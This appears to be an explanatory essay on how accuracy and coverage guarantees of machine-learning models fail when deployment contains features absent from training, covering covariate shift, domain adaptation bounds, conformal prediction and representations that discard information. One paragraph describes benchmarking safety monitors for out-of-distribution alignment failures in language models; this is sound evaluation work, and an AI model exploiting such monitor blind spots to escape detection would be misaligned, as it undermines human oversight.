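# Which guarantees survive when a deployed environment contains features absent from training data

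## What does it mean for a feature to be absent from training data?

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, and most promises about that behaviour assume that later cases will resemble those examples. The assumption fails when the deployed environment contains a new feature, meaning a property that matters to the task but was absent, or never varied, in the training data. For example, ice is a new feature for a car whose vision system was trained only on images of dry roads. Some public datasets are almost this limited. *Ithaca365* (2022), which presents a dataset that adds snow, rain and night driving, notes that KITTI, a dataset for self-driving research, was recorded only in sunny or clear weather. If engineers train a model on dry-road images to estimate the car's stopping distance, they may test it on more dry-road images and find small errors. When the car reaches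 an icy road in winter, that test result is still correct for dry roads but gives no information about the size of the model's errors on ice.

Companies that expect ice can train for it. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles of robotaxi driving in snowy conditions, software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and a system that automatically adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Zhou's *Open-environment Machine Learning* (2022) points out that preparing examples in advance requires knowing, or at least being able to estimate, what will change and how.

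The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. It gives a probability to each possible input (a dry road at noon, a dry road at dusk) and, for each input, to each possible answer. Its *support* is, roughly, the set of inputs with non-zero probability. Any single photograph has a probability of practically zero, so the formal definition works with regions instead. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, write it for a distribution μ as

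supp(μ) = { x : μ(U) > 0 for every open set U that contains x }.

An input belongs to the support of the training distribution if every region around it, however small, has positive probability. A finite training set can miss such an input because it is rare, but more data from the same source would eventually include it. Collecting more data this way would never produce an input outside the support.

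A *representation* is the internal description, usually a list of numbers, that a model computes from its raw input and bases its output on. Two inputs with the same representation get the same output. A *guarantee* is a statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, this result follows, with at least this probability". A guarantee for the dry-road model might be that if new images come from the same distribution as the test images, the average error stays below a stated bound with probability at least 95%. This statement is still true when the road is icy, but its assumption fails there, so it no longer bounds the error. A guarantee survives a new feature if its assumptions still hold, or if someone can prove a weaker version without the assumptions that fail.

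### Familiar inputs in new proportions

Many changes between training and deployment involve no new feature at all. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, describe the standard correction, which gives each training example x the weight

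w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x),

where p_s is the density of x in training (the source) and p_t its density in deployment (the target). Suppose that 90% of the training images show dry roads and 10% wet ones, that the model errs on 1% of the dry images and 4% of the wet ones, and that the car then moves to a city where half the roads are wet. Its average error in training was 1.3%. The weights multiply each wet example by 5 and each dry one by 5/9, and the corrected estimate is 2.5%. Nobody had to collect a label in the new city.

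The correction needs what Johansson and colleagues call sufficient support, meaning that there is some ε > 0 such that p_s(x) ≥ ε for every x that can occur in deployment. When ε is very small, a few examples get very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic. For ice, p_s(x) is zero, so there are no examples to reweight. The underlying reason, given by Chen and Xia, is that outside the support of the training distribution, any values for the probability of each answer given the input agree equally well with that distribution. The relation between input and answer may well be the same on ice as in training, but the training distribution doesn't determine what it is on ice.

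Researchers use "covariate shift" both for changes in how often inputs occur and for inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Below, *ordinary* covariate shift means the harmless kind, where familiar inputs only become more or less common.

### Three ways to be absent

The simplest case is an *out-of-range value*, where a recorded variable takes a value that it never took in training. Suppose the car's thermometer readings ran from 5 to 30 °C in training, and tonight it reads −10 °C. The training data show how stopping distance varied with temperature within that range, and an engineer can extend the trend, but the trend may change outside the range, as it can here because water freezes. Small excursions are common and mostly harmless. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent whose model of the world gives missiles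 a maximum range of 50 km and which encounters one that flies 51 km. The missile is technically new, but they expect it to make little difference. Combinations of values can also be out of range. If training data cover wet roads by day and dry roads by night, they include both wetness and darkness, but a wet road at night is still outside their support.

A *constant variable* is present in the raw input but took a single value throughout training. Visible ice is an example: the pixels differ from those of dry asphalt, but every training image showed dry asphalt. Here there is no trend to extend. Let stopping distance be d = a + b·v + c·s, where v is a measure of speed and s is 0 for a dry surface and 1 for ice. If s was 0 in every training example, the last term was always zero and every value of c fits the data equally well. Chadwick and colleagues describe a simulated mission with this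 structure. An AI-controlled fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers, whose range stayed fixed throughout the agent's earlier experience. With the range fixed the agent succeeds. With a longer range the jet gets shot down, and the agent goes on sending aircraft along the same lines, only to lose them too. (The missile range is a constant variable only if the jet's sensor data carry it. If they do not, the example belongs to the next case.)

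An *unrecorded variable* affects outcomes but does not show up in the system's inputs. Black ice is nearly invisible, so a camera may produce much the same image as it would of bare road, even though friction is far lower and the car needs a longer distance to stop. If the car measures traction, friction becomes a recorded variable. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) studies a related problem, in which the deployed environment contains variables that no training environment recorded together. In its example, a hospital laboratory records lifestyle factors, blood tests and diseases. A research laboratory records blood tests and genomes, and would like to use the hospital's model to predict disease. The patients may come from the same population, so this problem can arise without any shift in distribution. The two laboratories' predictions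 must agree on average for each blood-test result, but Guo and colleagues prove that arbitrarily different predictors can satisfy that condition.

The same three cases cover a new class of object. Zhou discusses a forest monitor that diagnoses tree diseases from sensor signals and then meets a disease caused by an invasive insect new to the region. The correct answer is missing from the monitor's list of labels. In the inputs, the disease either pushes some signal or combination of signals beyond its training range, varies something that had been constant, or differs from known diseases only in ways that are unrecorded. Zhou notes that the training data may even contain examples of a new class under a familiar label, possibly because the recorded signals were too poor to tell them apart. The forest example also includes the other kinds of change. Sensors stop working when their batteries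 run out, new sensors are added, and a model built in summer has to work in winter. The change of season is ordinary covariate shift if winter only alters how often familiar readings occur, but it is a worse problem if the readings leave their summer range.

### Two maps of novelty

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, sort novelty by where it can be found. The world is in some state w. An agent never has w itself, only an observation x = P(w), where the perceptual operator P stands for the sensors and any processing outside the agent. A state w′ is a *world novelty* if its dissimilarity to every state encountered so far exceeds a threshold:

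min over past w of D(w, w′) > δ.

The measure D depends on the task, and the threshold δ allows a 51 km missile not to count as novel. An *observation novelty* meets the same condition, but with dissimilarity computed after the states have passed through P. An *agent novelty* occurs when the agent's recognition function fails to match x to any known state, or assigns it to a state reserved for new things. Matching x to the wrong known state does not qualify. The three kinds of novelty do not always occur together. A world novelty is "imperceptible" if it does not show up in the observations, and "ignored" if the agent matches it to a known state. A novelty in the observations or the agent but not in the world, such as one caused by a transmission glitch, is "faux".

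A change in an unrecorded variable can still be perceptible. Boult and colleagues give an example using CartPole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. The agent receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but does not observe gravity, the masses or any sideways force on the cart. If a sideways force appears, no single reading need look unusual, but the readings after a given push differ from those predicted, so Boult and colleagues classify the change as an observation novelty. A second, unseen cart that never affects the first would be imperceptible. A novelty does not always harm performance. They tested a near-optimal agent whose internal simulation kept the old values, and it did as well as before under moderate changes in gravity or push strength. It did worse under a sideways force, which changes which push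 is correct.

Dietterich (2024), in the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, describes three nested regions. The possible universe is everything that could occur, presumably without bound. Within it is the known universe, which the designer knows about, and within that is the modelled universe, which the system's features can represent. In a narrow system, the modelled universe covers only the task. His example is a classifier that identifies freshwater insects to measure the health of streams. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa, and the classifier reached about 90% accuracy on them. But the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and stream samples also contain leaves and trash. The remaining species, leaves and trash were in the known universe but outside the modelled one, because supervised deep learning acquires only features sufficient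 to separate its training classes.

| Case | On the winter road | In the scheme of Boult and colleagues | In the scheme of Dietterich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range value | Thermometer reads −10 °C after training at 5 to 30 °C | World and observation novelty | Usually inside the modelled universe |
| Constant variable | Visible ice after training on dry roads | World and observation novelty; "ignored" if the agent treats the ice as dry road | Inside the modelled universe only if the learned features happen to represent it |
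| Unrecorded variable | Black ice, with no measurement of friction | World novelty; imperceptible unless it alters later observations | Outside the modelled universe, though the designer may know of it |

The cited papers don't make the placements in the table, but the placements follow from their definitions. Boult and colleagues' scheme identifies where information about the feature gets lost, and so whether the fix is a better sensor or a better model. Dietterich's concerns whether anyone could have prepared for the feature. Waymo knew about ice, but evidently not about some other things, or not in enough detail. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the service spreads to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for.

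### Absence from the internet

Both schemes assume that someone can tell what the training data contained. That can be difficult even for a fixed, labelled dataset. Researchers train document classifiers on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents. In several studies, researchers tested such classifiers on document types they believed were new, including receipts and business cards. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that the dataset already contained receipts in its "budget" category and business cards in its "resume" category. The dataset's creators had never published category definitions, so the researchers had no way to know this.

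It is harder to tell which features are absent when a model was trained on much of the internet. Dietterich suggests that what such models represent nearly coincides with what is known, though he adds that what they have learned may be unreliable. Developers often do not disclose the training text or images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a model can then look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. A feature can also be absent from one stage of training but present in another. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlikely under the training distribution, separately for each stage: pretraining on broad data, fine-tuning on instructions and responses, and later training on, for instance, human preferences.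 A coding request in an odd format may be familiar from pretraining but new to instruction tuning. If the model fails on it, it does so because it did not follow the instructions, not because it lacks knowledge.

Some older robustness tests no longer test models on absent features, because newer training sets contain those features. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs, all of it absent from the curated dataset on which earlier models trained. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found the same kinds of damage in LAION, a large set of images from the web. They built six artificial distortions as a replacement, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Their evidence that these are newer to web-trained models is indirect. Besides the search results, they report that models do worse on the new distortions, and that a standard distance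 between sets of image features puts LAION-C at about 70 from LAION, against about 40 for ImageNet-C. The lower performance is weak evidence, because they tuned the strongest level of each distortion until people or a reference model could only guess. Models may do worse because little of the object is left in the image rather than because the distortion is unfamiliar. The distance is better evidence, although it relies on a learned representation, which may itself discard what is new.

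Other researchers estimate the overlap or control the training data themselves. *OODBench* (2026) compares the training data of open models with COCO-train-OOD, a set of images from the public collection COCO that are meant to be new to them. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that for at least 90% of such models the overlap is no more than 5%. The overlap cannot be counted this way for closed models, and their test set uses images from a different part of COCO. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no typing errors, and then adds errors at a controlled rate. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model of 7 billion parameters only on text from 1700 to 1913, so that everything later should be absent. Later information can still get in, because scanned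 books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and an earlier model with a 1930 cutoff could name the US president of 1936. Asking the model what it knows does not help, because, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out about a similar model of classical Chinese, a base language model cannot report its own cutoff. Both projects instead measure how improbable accounts of events from different years are under the model. Luo and colleagues found that the improbability rises after the cutoff in the historical models and stays comparatively flat in a modern one.

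Nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data of the largest models, so researchers mostly create the new feature themselves, by editing a familiar image or altering a well-known puzzle to make the usual answer wrong. Safety monitors are often small enough that researchers can train new ones and leave whole types of failure out of the training set. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) checks that they were left out by having a language model search samples of the training conversations for each excluded type. The model usually reported matches in under 1% of the sampled conversations, and most of those matches were mistaken. This check covers only the monitor's own training set, so if the monitor was built from a pretrained language model, the same failures may still have appeared in its pretraining text.

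## Why do ordinary accuracy and coverage guarantees lapse?

Even when engineers know exactly which feature their training data lack, they cannot learn from those data what the feature does. Suppose a problem has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and x2 is 0 in every training example. The correct rule could be A, y = x1, or B, y = x1 XOR x2, which equals 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Both rules fit every training example, but they give different answers whenever x2 is 1.

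| x1 | x2 | Answer under rule A | Answer under rule B | Occurs in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The rules agree on every training example, however many there are. Now let x2 = 1 in a fraction q of deployed cases. In each of those cases the rules require opposite answers, so any output is wrong under exactly one of them. Summed over all cases,

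(error under A) + (error under B) ≥ q,

and the larger of the two errors is at least q/2. If q is 20%, every learning algorithm has an error of at least 10% under one of two rules that both fit its training data perfectly. A predictor can achieve q/2 by tossing a coin whenever x2 = 1. The simplest fit to the data, which outputs x1 and ignores x2, has no errors under rule A and an error of q under rule B.

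*From Approximation to Emergence* proves the general version for any region of inputs that has zero probability in training and positive probability in deployment. The proof constructs two labellings that agree outside the region and are opposite inside it, which is possible only if the labels in the region are unconstrained. If an engineer knows on other grounds that x2 cannot affect the answer, they can discard rule B, and the lower bound no longer applies.

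If the system records x2, it can refuse to answer whenever x2 = 1. Under either rule, it then makes no errors on the cases it answers, and a person or a fallback has to handle the remaining fraction q. (Here the engineers know which variable to watch; algorithms that have to discover it need further assumptions.) If the system does not record x2, its only input is x1, and it cannot identify which cases to refuse. If x2 is independent of x1, then whichever values of x1 the system refuses, a fraction q of the cases it answers still have x2 = 1, and the error rates under the two rules on the answered cases still sum to at least q. The system can remove this error only by refusing every case. Not recording x2 also raises the worst-case error rate from q/2 to q (for q up to one half), because the input does not indicate when to toss the coin. The best available predictor under rule B therefore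 outputs x1 and errs in a fraction q of cases, even if the engineers are told that rule B is correct.

### Bounds on average error

A *generalisation bound* limits how far a model's true error can exceed its error on a sample. It usually assumes that the sample and the future cases come from one distribution. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version that shows what this assumption contributes. Write S for training (the source) and T for deployment (the target). With high probability, the learned model ĥ satisfies

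R_T(ĥ) ≤ min_h R_S(h) + 2C·√(V/n) + E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)| + TV(P_S, P_T).

R is the average error, n the number of training examples, C a constant, and V the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings the class of models can produce. f(x) is the probability that the correct answer to x is 1. TV is the *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. If training and deployment are identical, the last two terms are zero and the ordinary bound remains. More data from the same source shrinks only the term containing n.

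In the two-rule problem, suppose that the system records x2 and that x1 behaves as before. The event x2 = 1 has probability 0 in training and q in deployment, so the total-variation distance is q and the bound correctly allows an error of about q. The engineers can estimate q without labels by counting how often x2 = 1 in deployed inputs. If the system does not record x2, the inputs consist of x1 alone, their distribution is unchanged, and the distance is zero. But under rule B, the correct answer to x1 = 0 is 1 with probability q in deployment, whereas it was always 0 in training, so the third term is q. The bound has the same value as before, but nobody can estimate the third term without correct answers from deployment.

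Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found the total-variation distance unsatisfactory for other reasons. Finite samples do not allow an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that could never affect the models under consideration. For a class H of models they prove, leaving out a term for sampling error, that every h in H satisfies

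ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

Here ε is again the average error. The divergence d_HΔH is based on how often two models in H disagree with each other. It is twice the largest change in that rate, over all pairs, between training and deployment. Estimating it takes only unlabelled inputs. The last term is

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)],

the combined error of the single model that does best on both distributions together. Computing λ requires ε_T, and hence labels from deployment. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case, and say that if λ is large there is no hope of finding a good model by training on the source alone.

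If H contains rules A and B and the system records x2, the two rules never disagree in training but disagree in a fraction q of deployed cases. Half the divergence is then q, and λ is zero. If x2 is missing from the inputs, or if every model in H ignores it, the divergence is zero and under rule B λ equals q. A measured divergence of zero may therefore mean that nothing relevant changed, or that no model in H uses what changed. The divergence can also miss a relevant change when engineers compute it on a learned representation that has dropped x2. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents impossibility theorems showing that a learner without deployment labels needs both a small divergence and a small λ, so the role of λ is not specific to this proof.

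### Importance weighting

The weights w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x), which correct for ordinary covariate shift, are undefined for inputs with a new feature because p_s(x) is zero there. The calculation still runs without an error because it evaluates the ratio only at training examples, none of which has the feature. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted average then understates every model's true loss, provided the loss is always above zero. The difference is exactly the part of the loss that comes from inputs outside the training support.

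The corrected estimate can even fall when the true error rises. In the earlier example, training images were 90% dry and 10% wet, the error rates were 1% and 4%, and the corrected estimate for a city with half its roads wet was 2.5%. If the car moves to a city where 40% of roads are dry, 40% wet and 20% icy, the weights are 4/9 for dry examples and 4 for wet ones, and the estimate drops to 0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.0%. The true error is 2.0% plus one fifth of the model's error rate on ice, so it could be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

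When training covers everything in deployment, the correct weights average to 1 over the training data. Here they average to 0.8, and the shortfall is the share of icy roads in deployment. An average below 1 is therefore a warning sign, but practitioners often rescale their weights to average 1, which removes the sign and brings the estimate back to 2.5%. A statistical test for whether training and deployment inputs differ would not help much either. Fang and colleagues point out that it should come out positive for any shift, whether or not deployment contains inputs absent from training.

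Fang and colleagues' own repair relies on labelled data from deployment. In one demonstration, coloured points fill four squares, training covers only the two on the left, and deployment covers all four. Importance weighting succeeds in one version of the task and fails completely in another. They add four labelled points from deployment, one in each square. They use the points inside the training support to set the weights, and train directly on the others. Their method does well in both versions.

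### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set or interval. It guarantees *coverage*, meaning that the set contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability 1 − α. Suppose engineers want 90% coverage for predicted stopping distances. They keep 99 stops out of training as calibration data and compute the model's error on each. They take the 90th smallest error, say 3 metres, and report every later prediction as the model's estimate plus or minus 3 metres. In general, the method takes the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of n errors.

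The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%. This holds even for a poor model, though its intervals will be wide. A stop on ice is not exchangeable with 99 stops on dry roads. Errors on ice may all be larger than the 99 dry-road errors, in which case the interval misses every time.

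Barber, Candès and colleagues measured this loss of coverage on 2020 US presidential election data in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022). They predicted the change in each county's Democratic vote from its demographics, training on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and testing on the other 1,957. Region was therefore constant in training, and it was not an input to the model. Intervals meant to cover the true change 90% of the time did so in 74% of the test counties with one regression method and 78% with another. Giving more weight to training counties that resembled the test county in 2016 raised coverage to between 82% and 84%.

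Another weighted version uses the density ratio from importance weighting, so a new feature can enlarge the prediction set. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe this version in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. The new input also gets a weight, attached to an infinite error, and if that weight exceeds a fraction α of the total, the prediction set contains every possible answer. An input far outside the training support would have an enormous ratio and therefore get this set, which is valid but useless except as a sign that the data don't rule out any answer. The method needs an accurate ratio, however, and Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate one from the raw text of prompts. They instead estimate it from numerical summaries of the prompts and replace the new prompt's weight with a number computed from the calibration data. On MMLU, a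 multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this gave more reliable coverage than the standard method. The replacement keeps the sets small enough to use, but it also means that a prompt no longer gets a larger set because it is unlike the calibration prompts.

### What remains when new cases are rare

Some coverage survives if the engineers can cap the share of new cases. Suppose that each deployed case has the new feature with probability at most q, and that the other cases follow the calibration distribution. Coverage on the familiar cases is still at least 1 − α. On the new ones it could be zero. Overall,

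coverage ≥ (1 − q)(1 − α).

If conformal intervals cover 90% of familiar cases and 10% of deployed cases are new, guaranteed overall coverage falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, because the guarantee doesn't extend to the new cases. Engineers who know that at most 5% of cases will be new can keep overall coverage above 90% by calibrating for 95% coverage on familiar cases. If 10% are new, they would need to cover every familiar case, which generally requires intervals of unlimited width.

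Barber and colleagues prove a bound that does not require such a clean division into familiar and new. In its unweighted form it is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1))·Σ TV(Z, Zⁱ),

where Z is the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new case and the i-th calibration case swapped. For independent cases, each distance in the sum is at most 2d − d², where d is the total-variation distance between a calibration case and the new one. With 10% new cases, d is at most 0.1, each term is at most 0.19, and the guaranteed coverage is about 71%. A simpler argument in the same paper compares the real sequence with an exchangeable one, which here differs only in the distribution of the last case, and gives 80%. The figure of 81% is higher because the subtraction in the simpler argument treats all the displaced familiar cases as ones that the interval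 would have covered, whereas it could have missed a tenth of them anyway.

Barber and colleagues' bound is more useful when conditions change over time. They give a calibration case from k steps ago the weight ρᵏ, for some ρ below 1. If the distribution moves by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 2 percentage points for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. New features more often appear abruptly. If a feature appeared k steps ago and the distribution has been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ. This guarantees nothing on the first icy day, but once the car has recorded the true distances of 300 icy stops, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee coverage, without further assumptions, for a case from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the earlier data.

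Later work has tightened the bound without removing this limit. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the resulting bounds are generally tighter. In the worst case for the car, where every error on ice exceeds every error on dry roads, this distance is also 0.1 for a 10% share of ice. *C-GRPO* (2026) tests a total-variation bound on a language model trained and calibrated on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Coverage stayed above the bound, as it should for a valid lower bound, on test sets increasingly different from GSM8K, including the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. But the distance for the next deployment is hard to know because, as Lin and colleagues note, it depends on the correct answers there.

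A cap on q has the same problem, since it has to come from outside the training data. Weather records might supply one for ice, but only as an average over the year, and new cases tend to arrive together. If 10% of a year's stops are on ice, coverage over the year is at least 81%, but on a day when every road is frozen, q is 100% and the guaranteed coverage is zero.

### Unrecorded common causes

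In the two-rule problem without x2, the inputs look the same as in training while the correct answers change. Statisticians know a common form of this problem as *confounding*, where an unrecorded variable U influences both the input X and the answer Y. What a model learns about Y from X is then an average over the values of U:

P(Y | X) = Σ_u P(Y | X, u)·P(u | X).

If the distribution of U changes, the weights P(u | X) change, and so does the average P(Y | X), even though each P(Y | X, u) stays the same.

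Suppose a clinic's model estimates the risk of pneumonia from whether a patient has a cough. In the training data, 20% of patients have influenza strain A. Half of these cough and 9% develop pneumonia, equally often with and without a cough. Of the uninfected patients, 10% cough and none develop pneumonia. The next winter, strain B replaces strain A. It infects as many people and makes them cough as often, but 54% of those infected develop pneumonia. In both winters 18% of patients cough. Among those who cough, the share with pneumonia rises from 5% to 30%, but the model still estimates 5%. No check on the inputs detects the change, since the importance weights are all 1, and the total-variation distance and the divergence of Ben-David and colleagues are both zero.

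These numbers make the two strains' effects on coughing identical. More often the inputs change as well. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) shows that a shift in a hidden confounder can change the inputs, the answers and the relation between them at once. Many correction methods assume that one of these stays fixed. In the paper's simulation, Y increases with X within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data finds that it decreases. Three methods designed to generalise across environments behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean, recovered the right direction, and adding a variable that carries information about the confounder improved the predictions further.

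Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, recommend nearly the opposite, a model that uses only what stays the same. They study a linear model in which an unrecorded e influences both sides. With a single input, it is x = z + δe + noise and y = βx + γe + noise, and the best linear predictor has the slope

β + δγ·E[e²]/E[x²].

The second term comes from the confounder. It disappears only if e has no effect on x or no effect on y. Otherwise, it generally changes when the spread of e changes. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues note that reweighting the inputs does not fix this. With several inputs, their method compares unlabelled inputs from training and deployment, and penalises the model for relying on combinations whose variances or covariances differ between the two. The model loses some accuracy in training but becomes more stable.

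Both remedies work only if the confounder affects the data the system records. At the clinic, the two winters have the same summary statistics and variances, so neither the added statistics nor the penalty would change anything. A laboratory test for the strain would help, because the clinic could then record the strain and send every patient with an unfamiliar result to a doctor. The test would not show how dangerous strain B is, since no training patient had it.

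## How can a learned representation hide a new feature from later checks?

A check can't use a recorded variable that the model has already discarded. In the two-rule problem, a system that records x2 can refuse every case where x2 = 1. But suppose a network first turns each input into the representation φ(x1, x2) = x1, and an engineer builds the refusal rule on this representation. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) both become 1, so the rule must either refuse both or answer both.

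The same applies to anything that takes only the representation as its input. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then for every function g,

g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)).

Here g can be a predictor, the distance to the nearest training example, a density score, or a certificate that the answer is safe. More data or a larger model for g makes no difference. An input with a new feature *merges* with a familiar one if the two get the same, or nearly the same, representation or answer. Near-merging has similar effects. If g changes by at most L for each unit of distance in the representation, then

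|g(φ(x)) − g(φ(x′))| ≤ L·‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

The distance to the k-th nearest training example has a Lipschitz constant L of 1, so it changes by no more than the representation does. If the representation of an icy road lies 0.01 units from that of a dry road, their scores differ by at most 0.01.

After φ drops x2, the worst-case error is q rather than q/2, as if the system had never recorded x2. But the raw input still contains x2, so a check that reads the raw input, or a different representation of it, could use x2.

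Image classifiers can give images that look nothing alike the same class scores or nearly the same representation. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that can also run in reverse. Its last layer outputs as many numbers as the image contains. Of these, 1,000 are scores for the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. They also produced approximately the same effect in a standard network by searching for such images. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that for any input to a standard network, it is easy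 to find another that looks entirely different but has nearly the same representation. Researchers constructed all these images on purpose, so the results show that such matches are possible but not how often they occur in deployment.

In the reversible network, the ignored numbers still held the information that distinguished the images. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore proposed training the network so that these numbers carry no information about the label. Their guarantee for this method assumes that in deployment the ignored numbers neither become more informative about the label nor change what the scores mean. A new feature can break either condition. Under rule B, for example, x2 = 1 reverses the meaning of x1.

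### Matching training and deployment

Some methods encourage merging deliberately. If a car moves to a city with paler asphalt, its engineers may want a representation that ignores the colour of the road. *Domain-invariant* training looks for a representation Z = φ(X) and a predictor f that minimise

(error of f∘φ in training) + α·d(p_s(Z), p_t(Z)),

where d is a distance between the distributions of representations in training and in deployment, and α sets its importance. Computing this takes labels from training but only unlabelled inputs from deployment. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues seems to justify the method, because making the two distributions alike shrinks the divergence.

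Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the objective reaches zero but the model is always wrong in deployment. Each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the correct answer is 1 whenever the second is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in training and the same sign in deployment. A representation that keeps only the second coordinate leads to a perfect predictor. One that keeps only the first also allows zero training error, by answering 1 when that coordinate is negative, but that predictor gets every deployed case wrong. Either coordinate alone has the same distribution in training and deployment, so the objective is zero for both representations and can't be used to choose between them.

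Ben-David and colleagues' bound remains true, but only part of it improves. Johansson and colleagues show that computing a representation first can only lower the divergence and can only raise λ, the combined error of the best single model. The objective includes the first quantity and omits the second. Their own bound has a separate term for the information that a representation loses:

R_t(f∘φ) ≤ E_s[w(z)·ℓ(f(z), y)] + M·d_supp + η.

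The first term is the reweighted training loss. The weight w is the density ratio p_t(z)/p_s(z) where the training density is at least ε, and 1 elsewhere. M is the largest possible loss, and d_supp is the extra probability that deployment gives to representations that were rare or absent in training. The last term simplifies to

η = E over deployed x of [ E{ℓ(f(φ(x)), y) : y from p_t(y | φ(x))} − E{ℓ(f(φ(x)), y) : y from p_s(y | φ(x))} ].

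This is the true deployment loss minus the loss that would result if each representation z still had the same distribution of answers, p(y | z), as in training. As with an unrecorded common cause, this difference can be large even if p(y | x) never changes, because p(y | z) averages over all the inputs x that share z, and deployment changes their proportions.

In the two-rule problem, suppose φ keeps only x1 and the predictor outputs x1. The first two terms of the bound are then zero, and η is zero under rule A but q under rule B. The training data and the deployed inputs are the same under both rules, so η can't be calculated from them, and the term is annotated "Unobservable" in the bound. If φ keeps both variables, η is zero and d_supp is q. The engineers can estimate d_supp without labels, as they can the total-variation distance in Tian's bound.

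Whenever φ is invertible, meaning the input can be recovered from the representation, η is zero. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, less invertible representations have a larger η. This would support training a network to reconstruct its input as well as predict the answer.

Domain-invariant training can still work. In one standard test, a model learns from plain handwritten digits and is tested on digits laid over colour photographs. Models trained only on the plain digits exceed 55% accuracy, and methods that also use unlabelled photographs exceed 80%. In Johansson and colleagues' experiments, the main problem was that the predictor learned in training no longer used the information in the representation correctly, not that the information was lost. They removed some digits from deployment, and domain-invariant training did steadily worse as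 the proportions of digits in training and deployment diverged. When they kept the representation and refitted only the predictor with deployment labels, it did almost as well as a model trained entirely on those labels.

### Domain feature collapse

Ordinary supervised training can also discard a feature without any instruction to do so. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers trained on a single domain, such as chest X-rays or satellite images. When every training image is an X-ray, recognising that an image is an X-ray does not help a model tell one disease from another. The paper's informal example is a classifier that labels Barney, the purple TV character, a dinosaur because it has learned to ignore colour.

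Their theorem uses *mutual information*. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero if the two are independent. The main assumptions are:

- The input consists of domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other.
- In training, x_y alone determines the label y.
- The representation z is a deterministic function of the input and is *sufficient*, meaning that it keeps everything the input reveals about y.
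- Among sufficient representations, training finds one that minimises I(x; z) − β·I(z; y), a loss that rewards information about the label and penalises all other information.

I(x_d; z) = 0 because information about the domain would make the representation longer without improving the prediction. Every sufficient representation has the same I(z; y), so they differ only in I(x; z). For a deterministic z, I(x; z) equals the entropy H(z), the number of bits needed to describe z. H(z) is at least I(z; y), and it reaches that minimum only if the label determines z completely. Since the label depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d, z must then be independent of x_d as well.

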